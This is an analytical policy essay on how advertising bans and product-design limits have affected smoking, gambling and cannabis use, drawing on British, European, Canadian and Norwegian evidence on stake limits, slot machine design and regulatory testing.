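Changes in the product can also mislead researchers. American cigarettes contained less and less tobacco from the mid-1950s, and smokers may have bought more of them to compensate. Quentin and colleagues explain that this could have raised cigarette sales before 1970, making slower growth afterwards look like an effect of the broadcast ban.

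Public attitudes are even harder to account for, because they and advertising bans influence each other. As smoking becomes less acceptable, fewer people smoke and fewer voters object to a ban, so researchers may attribute to the ban a decline that was already under way. But a ban can also make smoking less acceptable by removing the cowboys and racing cars that made it look glamorous. Researchers who adjust for changing attitudes would then remove part of the effect they were trying to measure, and more data wouldn't fully solve this problem.

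Bans may also make cigarettes cheaper. A company that can't advertise spends less and has fewer ways to persuade people to pay extra for its brand, so it may compete on price instead. Lower prices would offset some of the ban's effect on smoking. Governments therefore have a good reason to ban discounts along with advertisements, or to raise taxes at the same time, though this makes the effect of the advertising ban harder to evaluate.

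### What the ban leaves untouched

Plain packaging doesn't make cigarettes less addictive. In its guidelines, WHO discourages product features that attract buyers, such as coloured papers and pleasant smells, but an advertising ban doesn't limit nicotine or stop manufacturers from engineering how the smoke delivers it. For example, many filters have tiny holes that let in air. The holes lowered tar readings on testing machines, but smokers could compensate by drawing harder or covering them with their fingers. Menthol makes smoke feel cooler and easier to inhale, and the FTC reports that menthol cigarettes had 36% of the American market among major manufacturers in 2022.

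Changing any of this requires limits on how cigarettes are designed. The most ambitious proposal is to cap nicotine at a level too low to sustain addiction. Eric Donny and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, giving 840 smokers free cigarettes for six weeks. By the end, people given cigarettes with a normal nicotine content were smoking about 21 a day, while those given the lowest content, about a fortieth as much, were smoking about 15. The lowest-nicotine group therefore did not smoke more to compensate, though six weeks is short and some of them also smoked ordinary cigarettes.

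New Zealand came closest to capping nicotine in tobacco. A law passed in 2022 would have limited it to 0.8 milligrams per gram of tobacco from April 2025, but a new government repealed the law in early 2024.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limiting nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco in cigarettes and most other smoked tobacco products, compared with an average of about 17 in popular brands. It predicted that almost 13 million smokers would quit within a year of the rule taking effect. Opponents say smokers would not want cigarettes with 96% less nicotine, so the rule would amount to prohibition and create an illegal market.

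The cap is still a proposal. The FDA planned to give manufacturers two years to comply after making the rule final, and in 2026 researchers were still discussing what such a policy might achieve, as in Rutgers School of Public Health's *How a Nicotine Reduction Policy Could Reduce Smoking Disparities and Boost Productivity*. The agency has also loosened its regulation of other nicotine products. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches could reach the market. These would give smokers a legal alternative if a cap took effect, but they would also give tobacco companies new products to promote.

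## What have marketing limits done in gambling and cannabis?

For almost half a century, British law let casinos and other gambling businesses serve people who already wanted to gamble, but tried to stop them from encouraging gambling. Officials described the aim as meeting "unstimulated demand". Britain abandoned this rule in 2007. Several European countries have since moved back towards it, and Canada wrote a similar idea into its cannabis law. As with tobacco, the limits seem to discourage new customers more than they change existing customers' behaviour, and sellers have found ways round most of the limits.

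### Britain's unstimulated-demand rule

Britain outlawed betting houses in 1853, and legal betting shops did not return until May 1961, under the Betting and Gaming Act 1960. Rab Butler, the home secretary behind the Act, reputedly said that someone leaving a betting shop should feel as if he were leaving a brothel. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, the law required the shops to be drab and forbidding. Bookmakers could advertise very little, and until 1986 they couldn't install televisions or sell tea.

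To open a shop, a bookmaker needed a licence from the local magistrates, who could refuse it if existing betting shops already met the area's demand. The Gaming Act 1968 applied a stricter version of this test to casinos, which had spread quickly through loopholes in the 1960 Act. An applicant had to show substantial local demand that existing casinos did not meet. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Seven Years Later* notes that casinos could open only in specified towns and regions. They also couldn't advertise to the general public. They could admit only members and their guests, and a new member had to wait 48 hours (later 24) before playing, which discouraged people from joining to gamble on impulse. Leitzel's three-day wait for heroin would work the same way.

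The demand test also protected companies that already had licences. They could object that local demand was already met, and a newcomer would struggle to show unmet demand without advertising to test it. *OFGAM?* (2002), a legal analysis of the policy, argued that regulation under this rule was a substitute for competition.

The National Lottery, which began in late 1994, made the policy hard to defend. Its operator advertised on television with the government's approval, while casinos still had to prove that people wanted them. A speaker in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2002) said the lottery had changed the traditional Home Office approach for ever.

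In 2001, a government review chaired by the economist Sir Alan Budd recommended dropping the rule. Budd's committee argued that adults should be free to gamble as they liked, provided the games were honest and the law protected children and vulnerable people. It expected competition to regulate prices and quality, and it knew that foreign websites could already reach British gamblers. The committee accepted that easier access would probably increase problem gambling, and it wanted the industry to pay for research and treatment.

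The Gambling Act 2005, which took full effect in September 2007, followed much of this advice. It barred licensing authorities from considering expected demand for a new business and ended the compulsory wait at casinos. It also legalised gambling advertising in all media, according to *Young people's awareness of the timing and placement of gambling advertising*. An industry code kept most gambling adverts off television before 9 pm, but exempted adverts for bingo, and adverts for sports betting around televised matches.

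### Problem gambling before and after 2007

No national survey measured problem gambling during the decades when the rule was fully in force. Researchers ran the first in 1999, five years after the lottery began. They repeated it in 2007, before the Act took effect, and again in 2010.

*British Gambling Prevalence Survey 2010* (Wardle, Moody and colleagues, 2011) measured problem gambling with two questionnaires. One follows the DSM-IV, a psychiatric diagnostic manual. By this measure, 0.6% of adults were problem gamblers in 1999 and 2007, and 0.9% in 2010. The rise only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The other, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), has nine questions, and a score of 8 or more out of 27 counts as problem gambling. The rate on this measure was 0.5% in 2007 and 0.7% in 2010, a difference that chance could easily explain.

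In a sample of 7,756 people, 0.9% is about 70 people and 0.6% is about 47. The apparent rise in problem gambling therefore depends on roughly two dozen respondents.

Later surveys used different methods and produced very different figures:

| Year | Type of survey | DSM-IV | PGSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Gambling survey in people's homes | 0.6% | – |
| 2007 | Gambling survey in people's homes | 0.6% | 0.5% |
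| 2010 | Gambling survey in people's homes | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 2015 | National health surveys | 0.7% | – |
| 2021 | Health Survey for England | – | 0.3% |
| 2024 | Health Survey for England | – | about 1% |
| 2025 | Gambling survey, mostly online | – | 2.4% |

The 2015 figure comes from SBC News' *What the numbers say on problem gambling* (2017), which adds that an earlier health survey left out Wales and may have missed some cases. SBC News (2026) gives the 2021 and 2024 figures and notes that the pandemic disrupted the 2021 survey.

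The highest figure, from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, would mean about 1.3 million problem gamblers. But people admit less to an interviewer than on a screen, and the Commission cites research that attributes much of the gap between the two kinds of survey to this. Ridout, Roop and colleagues, who produce the new survey, warn against comparing it with the old ones. The difference between 0.6% in 1999 and 2.4% in 2025 reflects the change of method along with any change in gambling. Within the new series, the Commission found little change between 2023 and 2025.

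The Institute of Economic Affairs' *New data show no rise in problem gambling since 1999* uses the older surveys to argue that liberalisation did no harm. Those surveys show no clear increase in problem gambling, but they are too small to rule out a moderate one.

Gambling itself became more common at first. The share of adults who had gambled in the past year, excluding those who played only the main lottery draw, rose from 48% in 2007 to 56% in 2010. But this growth didn't last in the places that the demand test had controlled. A witness told a House of Lords committee that fewer people were using casinos, bingo clubs, arcades and betting shops than in 1999, while online gambling and private lotteries had grown. The end of the demand test is therefore an unlikely cause of any rise in problem gambling. Television advertising for gambling websites is a more plausible cause, but it arrived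 along with faster internet connections and then smartphones, so nobody has separated their effects.

### Advertising bans in Europe

Spain offers the best evidence that marketing limits change how people gamble. Royal Decree 958/2020 confined most broadcast adverts to the early hours, banned gambling sponsorship of professional teams and stopped companies using bonuses to win new customers. *Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (Torrance, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies and reports, describes an analysis of Spanish data from 2013 to 2023. After the decree, the number of new accounts and the total amount bet fell and stayed lower, but the number of active accounts and the amount deposited did not change.

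People bet less but deposited as much. The two measures can differ because the total bet counts the same euros each time they are staked. A gambler who deposits €50 and keeps betting his winnings can stake €500 before the money runs out. Deposits are a better guide to how much of their own money people put at risk, and the decree had no visible effect on deposits.

Torrance and colleagues infer that Spanish gambling companies also turned to keeping existing customers and winning back lapsed ones after the decree. Earlier data had linked each extra €1 spent on bonuses to €1.60 in deposits, and each extra €1 spent on sponsorship to €4. The decree weakened most of these links, but the one between bonuses and deposits seemed to grow stronger. This shift could do more harm than recruiting new customers, because existing customers include the heavy gamblers.

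In 2024, Spain's Supreme Court annulled parts of the decree, including the ban on welcome offers. The main limits on football advertising remain in force, according to *Between fiscal returns and social harm*.

Italy passed a stricter law, the Dignity Decree of 2018, which banned almost all gambling advertising and sponsorship. Football clubs then began displaying names such as LeoVegas.news, a site that carried a gambling company's branding but did not directly offer bets. Tobacco companies had used the same tactic when they put cigarette brands on boots. Cryptocurrency and trading apps also bought sponsorships that gambling companies had given up, so fans may have swapped one risky product for another. Torrance and colleagues report that the ban did not slow the growth of the Italian gambling market, though they found little data on individual behaviour.

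Italy's gambling advertising ban still stands, but its scope and legal basis are in question. In October 2026, the communications regulator, AGCOM, proposed exempting ".news" and ".sport" brands only if they run real newsrooms, as the trade journalist Tupikova (2026) reported in *AGCOM Consults on Tighter Rules for Betting Infotainment Sites*. In November, an adviser to the EU's top court concluded that Italy should have notified the European Commission of the ban, although EU law does not rule out such bans (Tupikova, 2026, *Italy's Gambling Ad Ban Needed EU Notification, AG Says*). The judges need not follow this advice, but if they do, Italy may have trouble enforcing the ban until it passes the law again with proper notification.

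*Towards Understanding Contemporary Gambling Advertising in Sub‐Saharan Africa* describes Belgium's ban on gambling advertising, which took effect in July 2023 and covers both traditional and online adverts, including those on streaming services. But clubs may keep limited shirt sponsorship until 2027, and amateur sport has until 2028. Gambling companies have meanwhile moved money into podcasts, live streams and their own media. Researchers have barely begun to measure how this has affected gambling.

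The Netherlands legalised online gambling in 2021 and tightened its advertising rules soon afterwards. Since July 2023, companies have been allowed to advertise online only if they can show that at least 95% of the people they reach are 24 or older. In June 2026 the cabinet announced plans to ban online gambling adverts and bonuses completely. Ministers wanted to reverse a surge in addiction since legalisation, according to Gore-Langton's *Cabinet plans ban on online gambling ads and bonuses* (2026). NL Times' *Netherlands moves to near-total ban on online gambling ads amid loophole crackdown* (2026) describes the ban as "near-total", and the exceptions to the Belgian and Italian bans suggest that this is usually the more accurate term.

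Britain has relied more on voluntary limits. In 2019 the industry agreed not to show gambling adverts on television during live sport before 9 pm. *How did the 'whistle-to-whistle' ban affect gambling advertising on TV?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,049 live football matches from before and after the ban and found fewer adverts afterwards. But companies could still advertise before kick-off and on boards around the pitch. At the 2022 World Cup, they placed about 81% of their television adverts before the match.

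Obiol-Anaya, Vargas-Chaves and Cardenas-Gonzales (2026) reviewed 29 studies in *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance* and concluded that comprehensive legal bans reduce both exposure and new registrations, while partial or voluntary bans mostly move the marketing elsewhere. The evidence on harm is less clear. A comparison of 30 European jurisdictions, cited by Torrance and colleagues, found less disordered gambling where governments had more restrictions on online advertising, but no such link for outright bans. Countries with serious gambling problems may be more likely to adopt bans, which would hide any benefit in this comparison.

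### Cannabis promotion in Canada and the United States

Canada legalised cannabis for adults in October 2018 and borrowed heavily from tobacco control. The Cannabis Act bans promotion, with some exceptions. Companies may not use endorsements or pictures of people, characters or animals, or associate a brand with a way of life that includes "glamour, recreation, excitement, vitality, risk or daring". They may not sponsor a concert or put their name on a stadium. Companies may give adults factual information about a product, in places and on websites that keep children out. The packet must be a plain colour with a prominent health warning, and it may carry only one logo or other brand element besides the brand name.

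American states with legal sales mostly have looser marketing rules than Canada. Colorado lets companies advertise in mass media if they have reliable evidence that no more than 28.4% of the audience is under 21, and California has a similar rule. Both states allow colourful branded packets if they are child-resistant and don't appeal to children. The International Cannabis Policy Study, which surveys both countries, has found that people in American states with legal sales notice more cannabis marketing than Canadians do.

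Sheikhan and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2021) checked the websites and social media accounts of licensed Canadian cannabis firms. Most firms with an online presence had broken at least one marketing rule, often by failing to check visitors' ages or by making cannabis look glamorous. Plain packaging is easier to enforce because an inspector can see a violation on the shelf.

In Ontario, cannabis shops multiplied while the federal promotion rules stayed much the same. The province had no legal shops in October 2018 and allowed only 25 in April 2019. It then dropped its cap, and by late 2021 it had more than 1,000, all privately owned. Daniel Myran and colleagues (2022) studied emergency visits for cannabis hyperemesis syndrome, a condition that causes severe vomiting in heavy users. Visits did not jump when Canada legalised cannabis, but they rose by about 49% at the start of the period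 when shops and products multiplied. A second study by Myran's group found a similar pattern for cannabis-induced psychosis, with a rise of about 30%.

This second period began in March 2020, along with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed both how people used cannabis and when they went to hospital. Doctors had also become better at recognising the vomiting syndrome. But the results suggest that promotion limits can't offset rapid growth in shops and stronger products. The limits may have made the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can tell without a comparable place that allowed cannabis promotion.

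In Canada, the share of people who reported using cannabis in the past year rose from 22% in 2018 to 26% in 2024, according to the government's Canadian Cannabis Survey. About a quarter of users took it daily or almost daily throughout that period. Some of the rise may have occurred because people were more willing to admit using cannabis once it was legal.

### Do marketing limits help illegal sellers?

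Sellers often argue that if the law stops them advertising, their customers will go to illegal competitors. Bjoerck (2026) reported this warning about the Dutch plan to ban gambling ads in *Netherlands gambling ad ban will 'hand the entire stage to illegal operators'*. The argument concerns channelisation, the share of total demand that legal, regulated sellers serve.

Estimates of channelisation depend on what researchers count:

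| Market | Legal share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch online gambling, 2025 | More than 90% | Players |
| Dutch online gambling, 2025 | About 50% | Money |
| Swedish gambling, 2024 | About 85% | Money |
| Ontario online gambling, 2024 | About 86% | Players who used a legal site |
| Canadian cannabis, 2024 | About 72% | Users who usually buy legally |
| Californian cannabis, 2024 | About 40% | Quantity |

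The gambling figures come from regulators or surveys they commissioned. The Canadian cannabis figure is from the government survey cited above, and the Californian one is from a market study for the state's cannabis regulator. All of these figures are rough because illegal sellers don't publish accounts.

The two Dutch figures can both be true if illegal sites attract the biggest spenders. Suppose 92% of players use legal sites and account for half the money spent. The other 8% would then each spend, on average, more than 11 times as much. So even if few gamblers use illegal sites, they could include many of the people a government most wants to protect.

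The industry is right that the illegal market is a serious problem. Michel Groothuizen, who chairs the Dutch regulator, called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator could beat a cross-border illegal market (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*). He has also said that the state hardly ever collects its fines on illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*). Legal Dutch gambling revenue fell to €4.1 billion in 2025 (Tupikova, 2026, *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*).

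But the Netherlands had also tightened deposit limits in October 2024 and raised its gambling tax in January 2025. Deposit limits directly affect heavy gamblers, who can avoid them by using an illegal site, so the limits are at least as likely to explain the missing money as the 2023 advertising rules.

The industry's claim has less support elsewhere. Ontario opened its online gambling market to private companies in 2022 and banned them from advertising bonuses to the general public. The share of players using legal sites rose from roughly 30% to about 86% within two years. Canada restricts cannabis promotion much more than California does, yet legal sellers have a much larger share of its market. California taxes legal cannabis heavily, and many of its cities and counties don't allow shops. In Canada, legal prices fell and thousands of shops opened. Price and convenience seem to matter more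 than advertising to people deciding where to buy.

The claim is more convincing for bonuses than for ordinary adverts, because a gambler who wants a free bet has a reason to look for a site that still offers one. In an Australian study that Torrance and colleagues describe, almost half of 20 young adults had used sign-up offers that Australian law prohibits, probably from foreign companies. The study illustrates how this might happen, though its sample is too small to show how common it is.

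A high legal share can also be misleading. Suppose that without advertising, people spend €80 million on legal gambling sites and €20 million on illegal ones. Companies then advertise, and legal spending rises to €130 million while illegal spending stays the same. Channelisation, the legal share of spending, has risen from 80% to 87%, but total spending has grown by 50%. A government that wants to reduce harm needs to know how much people lose on legal and illegal sites together, as well as the legal share.

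## Can design limits make gambling less harmful?

Design limits change the game itself, so they reach people who already gamble, whereas advertising rules mostly affect who starts. A cap on stakes or speed lowers the most that anyone can expect to lose in an hour. Its effect on harm is less certain, because gamblers can play for longer or switch to another game. The best results come from Norway, which removed all its slot machines and later replaced them with fewer machines on which players lost money more slowly and had to have a loss limit.

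### How gambling machines keep people playing

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years in Las Vegas interviewing machine gamblers and the people who designed the machines. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she reported that many heavy gamblers had stopped caring much about winning. They wanted to stay in "the machine zone", a state in which time, money and other people faded away, and a big win could annoy them because it broke the rhythm. The designers talked about increasing "time on device". Schüll found many of her gamblers through self-help groups, so her book better describes how addicted people experience the machines than how most customers do.

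Fast play helps sustain this state. The research review *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes interviews and focus groups with 48 British gamblers, several of whom compared rapid machine play to taking drugs. One problem gambler had switched from table roulette to the machine version because the table "wasn't quick enough for me".

Slot machines also pay out after a random number of plays, much like what psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Animals that get food on such a schedule keep pressing the lever long after the food stops. A gambler is in a similar position, since long losing runs are normal and so are not a sign that it is time to leave.

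A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries on the line and a third just above it. *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines* compares it to throwing a ball of paper at a bin and hitting the rim. The thrower learns to adjust the next throw, but a slot machine player learns nothing from a near miss because each spin is independent of the last.

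Experiments have produced mixed results on whether near misses keep people gambling. Denis Côté and colleagues (2003) had people play a machine that stopped paying after some early wins. Players who saw near misses in a quarter of these losing spins carried on for 33% more spins than players who saw none. But Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues (2020) found that near misses made pigeons give up sooner and had no effect on how long people persisted. In *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that near misses encourage people to continue but have no consistent effect on how they bet.

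The evidence is stronger for losses that a machine presents as wins. Suppose a player bets 5p on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 30p. She has lost 70p, but the machine flashes and plays a tune. Barton and colleagues found that such outcomes lead players to overestimate how much they are winning. Mike Dixon and colleagues showed in 2015 that the sound is partly responsible. When they replaced the tune with a negative sound, most players recognised the outcome as a loss.

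Autoplay places bets without the gambler having to decide to press the button each time. *A Literature Review and Gap Analysis of Emerging Technologies and New Trends* cites a survey of machine features which concluded that automatic betting could increase immersion and play. The survey is only weak evidence because it examined the machines, not how switching autoplay on or off affected gamblers.

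Louise Sharpe and colleagues tested several changes on working machines in Australian clubs and hotels, with 779 gamblers. One version took 5 seconds a spin instead of 3.5, one accepted no banknote above $20, and one had a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10. The banknote restriction changed nothing, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. Slowing the reels had little effect, but people lost less on machines with the $1 limit. A difference of 1.5 seconds may be too small to notice, so this result doesn't prove that speed is harmless.

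### What an hour of play costs

A simple formula shows how stake and speed combine:

expected hourly loss = stake × plays per hour × house edge

The house edge is the average share of each stake that the operator keeps. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning £1 bet on a single number returns £36, so the operator keeps an average of £1 in every £37 staked, or 2.7%. Verdict reported that people could bet £100 every 20 seconds on British betting-shop machines. That allowed 180 bets an hour. Online slots in Britain must take at least 2.5 seconds a spin, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. Their edge varies by game, and the table is based on an assumed edge of 5%.

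| Game | Maximum stake | Plays per hour | House edge | Expected hourly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | £9.72 |
| Online slots, age 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% | £360 |
| Online slots, age 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% | £144 |

At the same £2 stake, online slots can cost almost 15 times as much per hour as betting-shop roulette, because people can play them eight times as fast and the house edge is nearly twice as large. A stake limit therefore means little unless one also knows how fast people can play.

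These are averages, and a gambler can lose much more in a given hour. If he puts £100 on red 180 times, the standard deviation of the result is about £1,340, and he would lose more than £1,800 in roughly one hour out of six. With a £2 stake, the equivalent loss is about £37.

Few people ever played at the maximum. The RPC, a committee that checks the British government's impact assessments, cited 33,611 machines and a gross gambling yield (what operators keep after paying winnings) of about £1.8 billion a year. That is nearly £150 a day per machine, which a single player betting £100 a spin would be expected to lose in 18 minutes. The formula also assumes that the length of play stays the same. If a lower limit makes someone halve his stake but play for twice as long, he will lose the same amount.

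### Britain's 2019 stake cut

The £2 stake limit on betting-shop roulette took effect on 1 April 2019. Yield from these games fell by 46.4% in the year to September 2019, according to GGB News' *U.K. Betting Shops Hit By Stakes Reduction*, even though the limit applied for only half of that year.

Some of the money moved to other games. Betting-shop machines also offer slots-style B3 games, which already had a £2 maximum stake. B3 yield rose by about £200 million, or 18.5%, to £1.3 billion. This offset only part of the fall in roulette yield, but people who switched may have fared worse than if they had kept playing roulette at the lower limit. B3 games can run at 2.5 seconds a spin, so at an assumed 5% edge they can cost £144 an hour. The cut therefore reduced the most a person could expect to lose in an hour on one of these machines from £486 to about £144, rather than to the £9.72 for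 roulette alone.

Bookmakers had warned that thousands of betting shops would close. The campaigner Zarb-Cousin (2020) cited figures showing that the number of betting shops fell by 8%, from 8,320 to 7,681, in the year to March 2020. This was a substantial fall but well short of a collapse, and he attributed it to bookmakers moving customers online, where their costs are lower. Arcades, which also have slot machines, may have picked up some of the customers. Bjoerck (2026) reported in *Last orders for Britain's arcades?* that arcades have thrived as betting shops closed.

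It is much harder to say whether fewer people came to harm. GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies* reported that bookmakers called the police 1,803 times in 2019, down from 2,907 the year before, but that the regulator said other factors contributed. The pandemic then closed betting shops for long periods from March 2020. Velvet Glove Iron Fist (2022), a blog critical of the limit, rightly argued that these closures rule out a simple before-and-after comparison. Britain's problem-gambling surveys were too small and changed too often to show whether harm fell.

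The roulette machines were still a reasonable target. *Causal inference methods in gambling research* (James et al., 2023) describes an analysis of the 2007 British gambling survey that controlled for how many kinds of gambling each person did. In that analysis, playing these machines was the only activity still associated with problem gambling. But people with a gambling problem may seek out the machines, so the association doesn't show that the machines caused the problem. Other studies have singled out different games.

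### British rules for online games

In 2021 the Gambling Commission introduced new design rules for online slots. It chose slots because players lost more on them than on other products, an average of £67 a month compared with £45 for betting, according to Chambers' *Gambling Commission announces measures to make online casino games safer by design*. The rules banned autoplay and set a minimum of 2.5 seconds a spin. In January 2025 the Commission extended most of the rules to other online casino games, with a minimum of five seconds a game.

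The Gambling Commission's current rules, in *RTS 14*, target the features described above. A player must release the button and press it again for each spin. Games may not have "turbo" or "slam stop" buttons that show the result sooner. They may not celebrate a payout no bigger than the stake, a rule aimed at losses presented as wins. Operators may not let people play several games at once or cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money. Several of these changes took effect together in 2021, so even a clear fall in slots play would not have shown which of them worked.

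Stake limits for online slots, which previously had no legal maximum, followed in 2025. The £5 limit began on 9 April, and the £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 began on 21 May. According to RPC's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024), the limits were meant to make losses less intense for people suffering from or at risk of gambling harm.

Slots revenue went on rising. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the limits began:

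| Online slots at the largest operators | January to March 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | £773 million | up 12% |
| Spins | 25.1 billion | up 7% |
| Average monthly active accounts | 4.8 million | up 6% |
| Yield per session | £3.82 | down from £4.01 |
| Spins per session | 124 | down from 136 |

People lost slightly less per session but played more sessions. Some operators had changed how they measure a session, so these figures are less reliable than those in the first three rows. In those rows, average losses rose about 6% per account and about 5% per spin from a year earlier.

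The limits had little visible effect on revenue because most play is well below them. Operators kept about 3p per spin, which at a 5% edge implies an average stake of roughly 60p. The average session lasted 15 minutes and cost less than £4, or about £15 an hour, far below the £360 an hour the rules allow. The limits could still have helped the few people who used to stake £20 or £50 a spin, but this would not show up in averages over 4.8 million accounts. The research organisation NatCen is evaluating the limits for the Commission, with early findings due by the end of 2026.

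In *A safer bet* (2021), the Institute of Economic Affairs argued that a £2 online stake limit would make games "unplayable for many gamblers". The government chose £5 for most adults, so the growth in slots revenue doesn't refute this. The growth does suggest that a limit well above the usual stake has very little effect on ordinary players and operators.

### Norway removes its slot machines

Norway went much further, stopping slot machines from accepting banknotes in 2006 and banning the machines on 1 July 2007. Norwegians then had no legal slot machines for about a year and a half, according to the Nordic Welfare Centre. The state gambling company introduced new terminals, mainly from 2009, but only about a fifth as many as there had been before.

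Players needed a personal card to use the new machines. The card connected each player to a central server, which capped losses, originally at 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month (then about £40 and £220). Players could set lower limits or exclude themselves, and the machine imposed a break after an hour of continuous play.

Norway's ban on banknotes in slot machines seems to have reduced both gambling and gambling problems among teenagers. Surveys of about 60,000 Norwegian teenagers found that they played slot machines 20% less often after the ban, and the share with a gambling problem also fell by 20%. The Australian banknote restriction had no effect, perhaps because players could still insert $20 notes, whereas Norwegians had to use coins.

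Researchers surveyed 1,293 adults in two waves during 2007 and found that people gambled less overall and had fewer gambling problems after the full ban on slot machines. This included even the most active machine players, and the researchers saw no sign of an illegal slot machine market. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, which covers a longer period, found some substitution. More women gambled in bingo halls and more people used foreign gambling websites, but both increases were much smaller than the fall in slot machine play.

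In a follow-up study after the ban, about half of former slot machine players had greatly reduced their gambling or stopped, while the rest gambled as much as before or more. People who sought treatment after the ban had more severe problems than earlier patients, and most gambled online or on sport. This could mean that the ban pushed some people towards worse forms of gambling, or that people whose only problem was slot machines no longer needed treatment.

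Norway's later record is harder to attribute to machine design. The number of problem gamblers fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in the next survey, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*. The state company had lowered its loss limits in the meantime, but the gambling authority attributed the fall to its own efforts to block payments to foreign sites and restrict their advertising. The rate of problem gambling had more than doubled between 2013 and 2019. The machines had compulsory limits throughout, but limits on one product can't prevent problems with all the others.

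Norway left gamblers no other machines to switch to, but smaller reductions in supply leave more room for substitution. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* reports that Italy removed 35% of its most common gambling machines between 2016 and 2019, but the number of a more addictive type rose by 7%.

### Compulsory and voluntary limits

Most gamblers don't use voluntary limits. In 2015, the Australian state of Victoria introduced a card that let people set limits on gaming machines, but players used it for well under 1% of the money they gambled.

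Encouraging gamblers to set their own deposit limits isn't enough to reduce their losses. In a 2019 trial with 4,328 online customers of the Finnish operator Paf, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues prompted a randomly chosen group to set a limit. The prompted customers were more likely to set one, but they lost about as much as the others. Gamblers can choose a limit too high to ever reach, or open an account with another company after reaching a lower one.

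Compulsory systems avoid some of these problems. Finland made players identify themselves at gambling machines and then required them to set limits before playing. Spending on the machines fell, and *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* found no significant shift to online gambling or other fast games. But the data cover 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted gambling and Finland was also reducing the number of machines, so the fall in spending can't be attributed to the limits alone.

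Britain is adopting a mixture of optional and mandatory limits. Since 30 September 2026, online operators have had to offer deposit limits that count everything a customer pays in, regardless of withdrawals, but customers need not use them. Evans (2026) reported in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* that from 30 June 2027, players using new models of gambling machines in shops, arcades and casinos will have to choose a time and loss limit at the start of each session or accept the default. The default can be no higher than 20 minutes and £150, and players can choose up to 60 minutes and £450. From October 2028, staff must also respond to alerts from the machines, according to the Gambling Commission's *Upcoming changes* (2026).

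The loss limits will rarely stop anyone. At £2 a spin and a 5% house edge, even a player who never pauses can expect to lose £48 in 20 minutes and £144 in an hour, so he will usually reach the time limit before the loss limit. He can then start again on the next machine, because Britain, unlike Norway, doesn't require a card that tracks players across machines. Machines already in use are exempt, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026).

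When gamblers set their limits also matters. In Gruber and Köszegi's theory, gamblers make sensible plans a week ahead and abandon them on the night. A limit that they set at home and couldn't raise until the next day would protect them from this, but British machines prompt them to set one when they are already at the machine and ready to play.

Stricter systems also restrict people who can afford their losses, and some of them will look for other places to gamble. *Gambling Commission* (2026), an article on an industry news site, describes the regulator's research into why people use illegal gambling sites. Two important reasons were that they wanted a site outside GamStop, the national scheme through which people ban themselves from gambling online, and that they were wary of checks on their personal data. A compulsory limit needs some identity check, or people can evade it with a second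 account. It is therefore easier to enforce on a machine in a shop than on a phone, where people can quickly find an unlicensed casino.

### How regulators test games

A speed limit or a loss limit exists only in software, which a company can change overnight. Section 97 of the Gambling Act 2005 (*Gambling software operating licence*) lets the Gambling Commission set standards for this software and require tests. The Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) sets out the procedure for online games.

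Before an operator releases a new game, an independent laboratory from the Commission's approved list must examine it. The laboratory runs statistical tests on the random number generator, checks the mathematics and reads the source code. It also plays the game by hand and has a computer play it a very large number of times, because slots payouts vary so much. If the standard deviation of the payout is five times the stake, it takes about a million spins to measure the average return to within one percentage point. The operator must send the laboratory's report to the Commission before releasing the game.

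Testing continues after release. Operators must compare what each game pays out with what it should pay out. If a game designed to return 95% of stakes returns 93% over a long enough period, something is wrong. Operators must also send a game back to the laboratory after any change that could affect fairness, such as a new way of calculating a bonus, but not after a cosmetic change, such as a character's new hat. Once a year, an approved laboratory audits whether the operator has been classifying its changes correctly.

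This system mainly protects players from being cheated. Laboratories check that a game doesn't show unrealistic near misses, for instance, but a near miss that arises by chance from the symbols on the reels is legal. Operators do their own testing for most of the rules meant to prevent excessive play, including those on speed, autoplay and spending limits. The Commission decides what needs outside testing partly by how easy a breach is to see. This makes sense for spin speed, because anyone with a stopwatch can catch a spin that takes only two seconds, while no player can tell from the screen whether a random number generator is fair.

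Under the same standards, a game must not "actively encourage" people to chase their losses or to continue after they indicate that they want to stop. The Commission gives examples, such as offering a free game to someone who is leaving, but timing a game can't settle borderline cases. An operator that tests its own games has a strong incentive to interpret such a rule narrowly.

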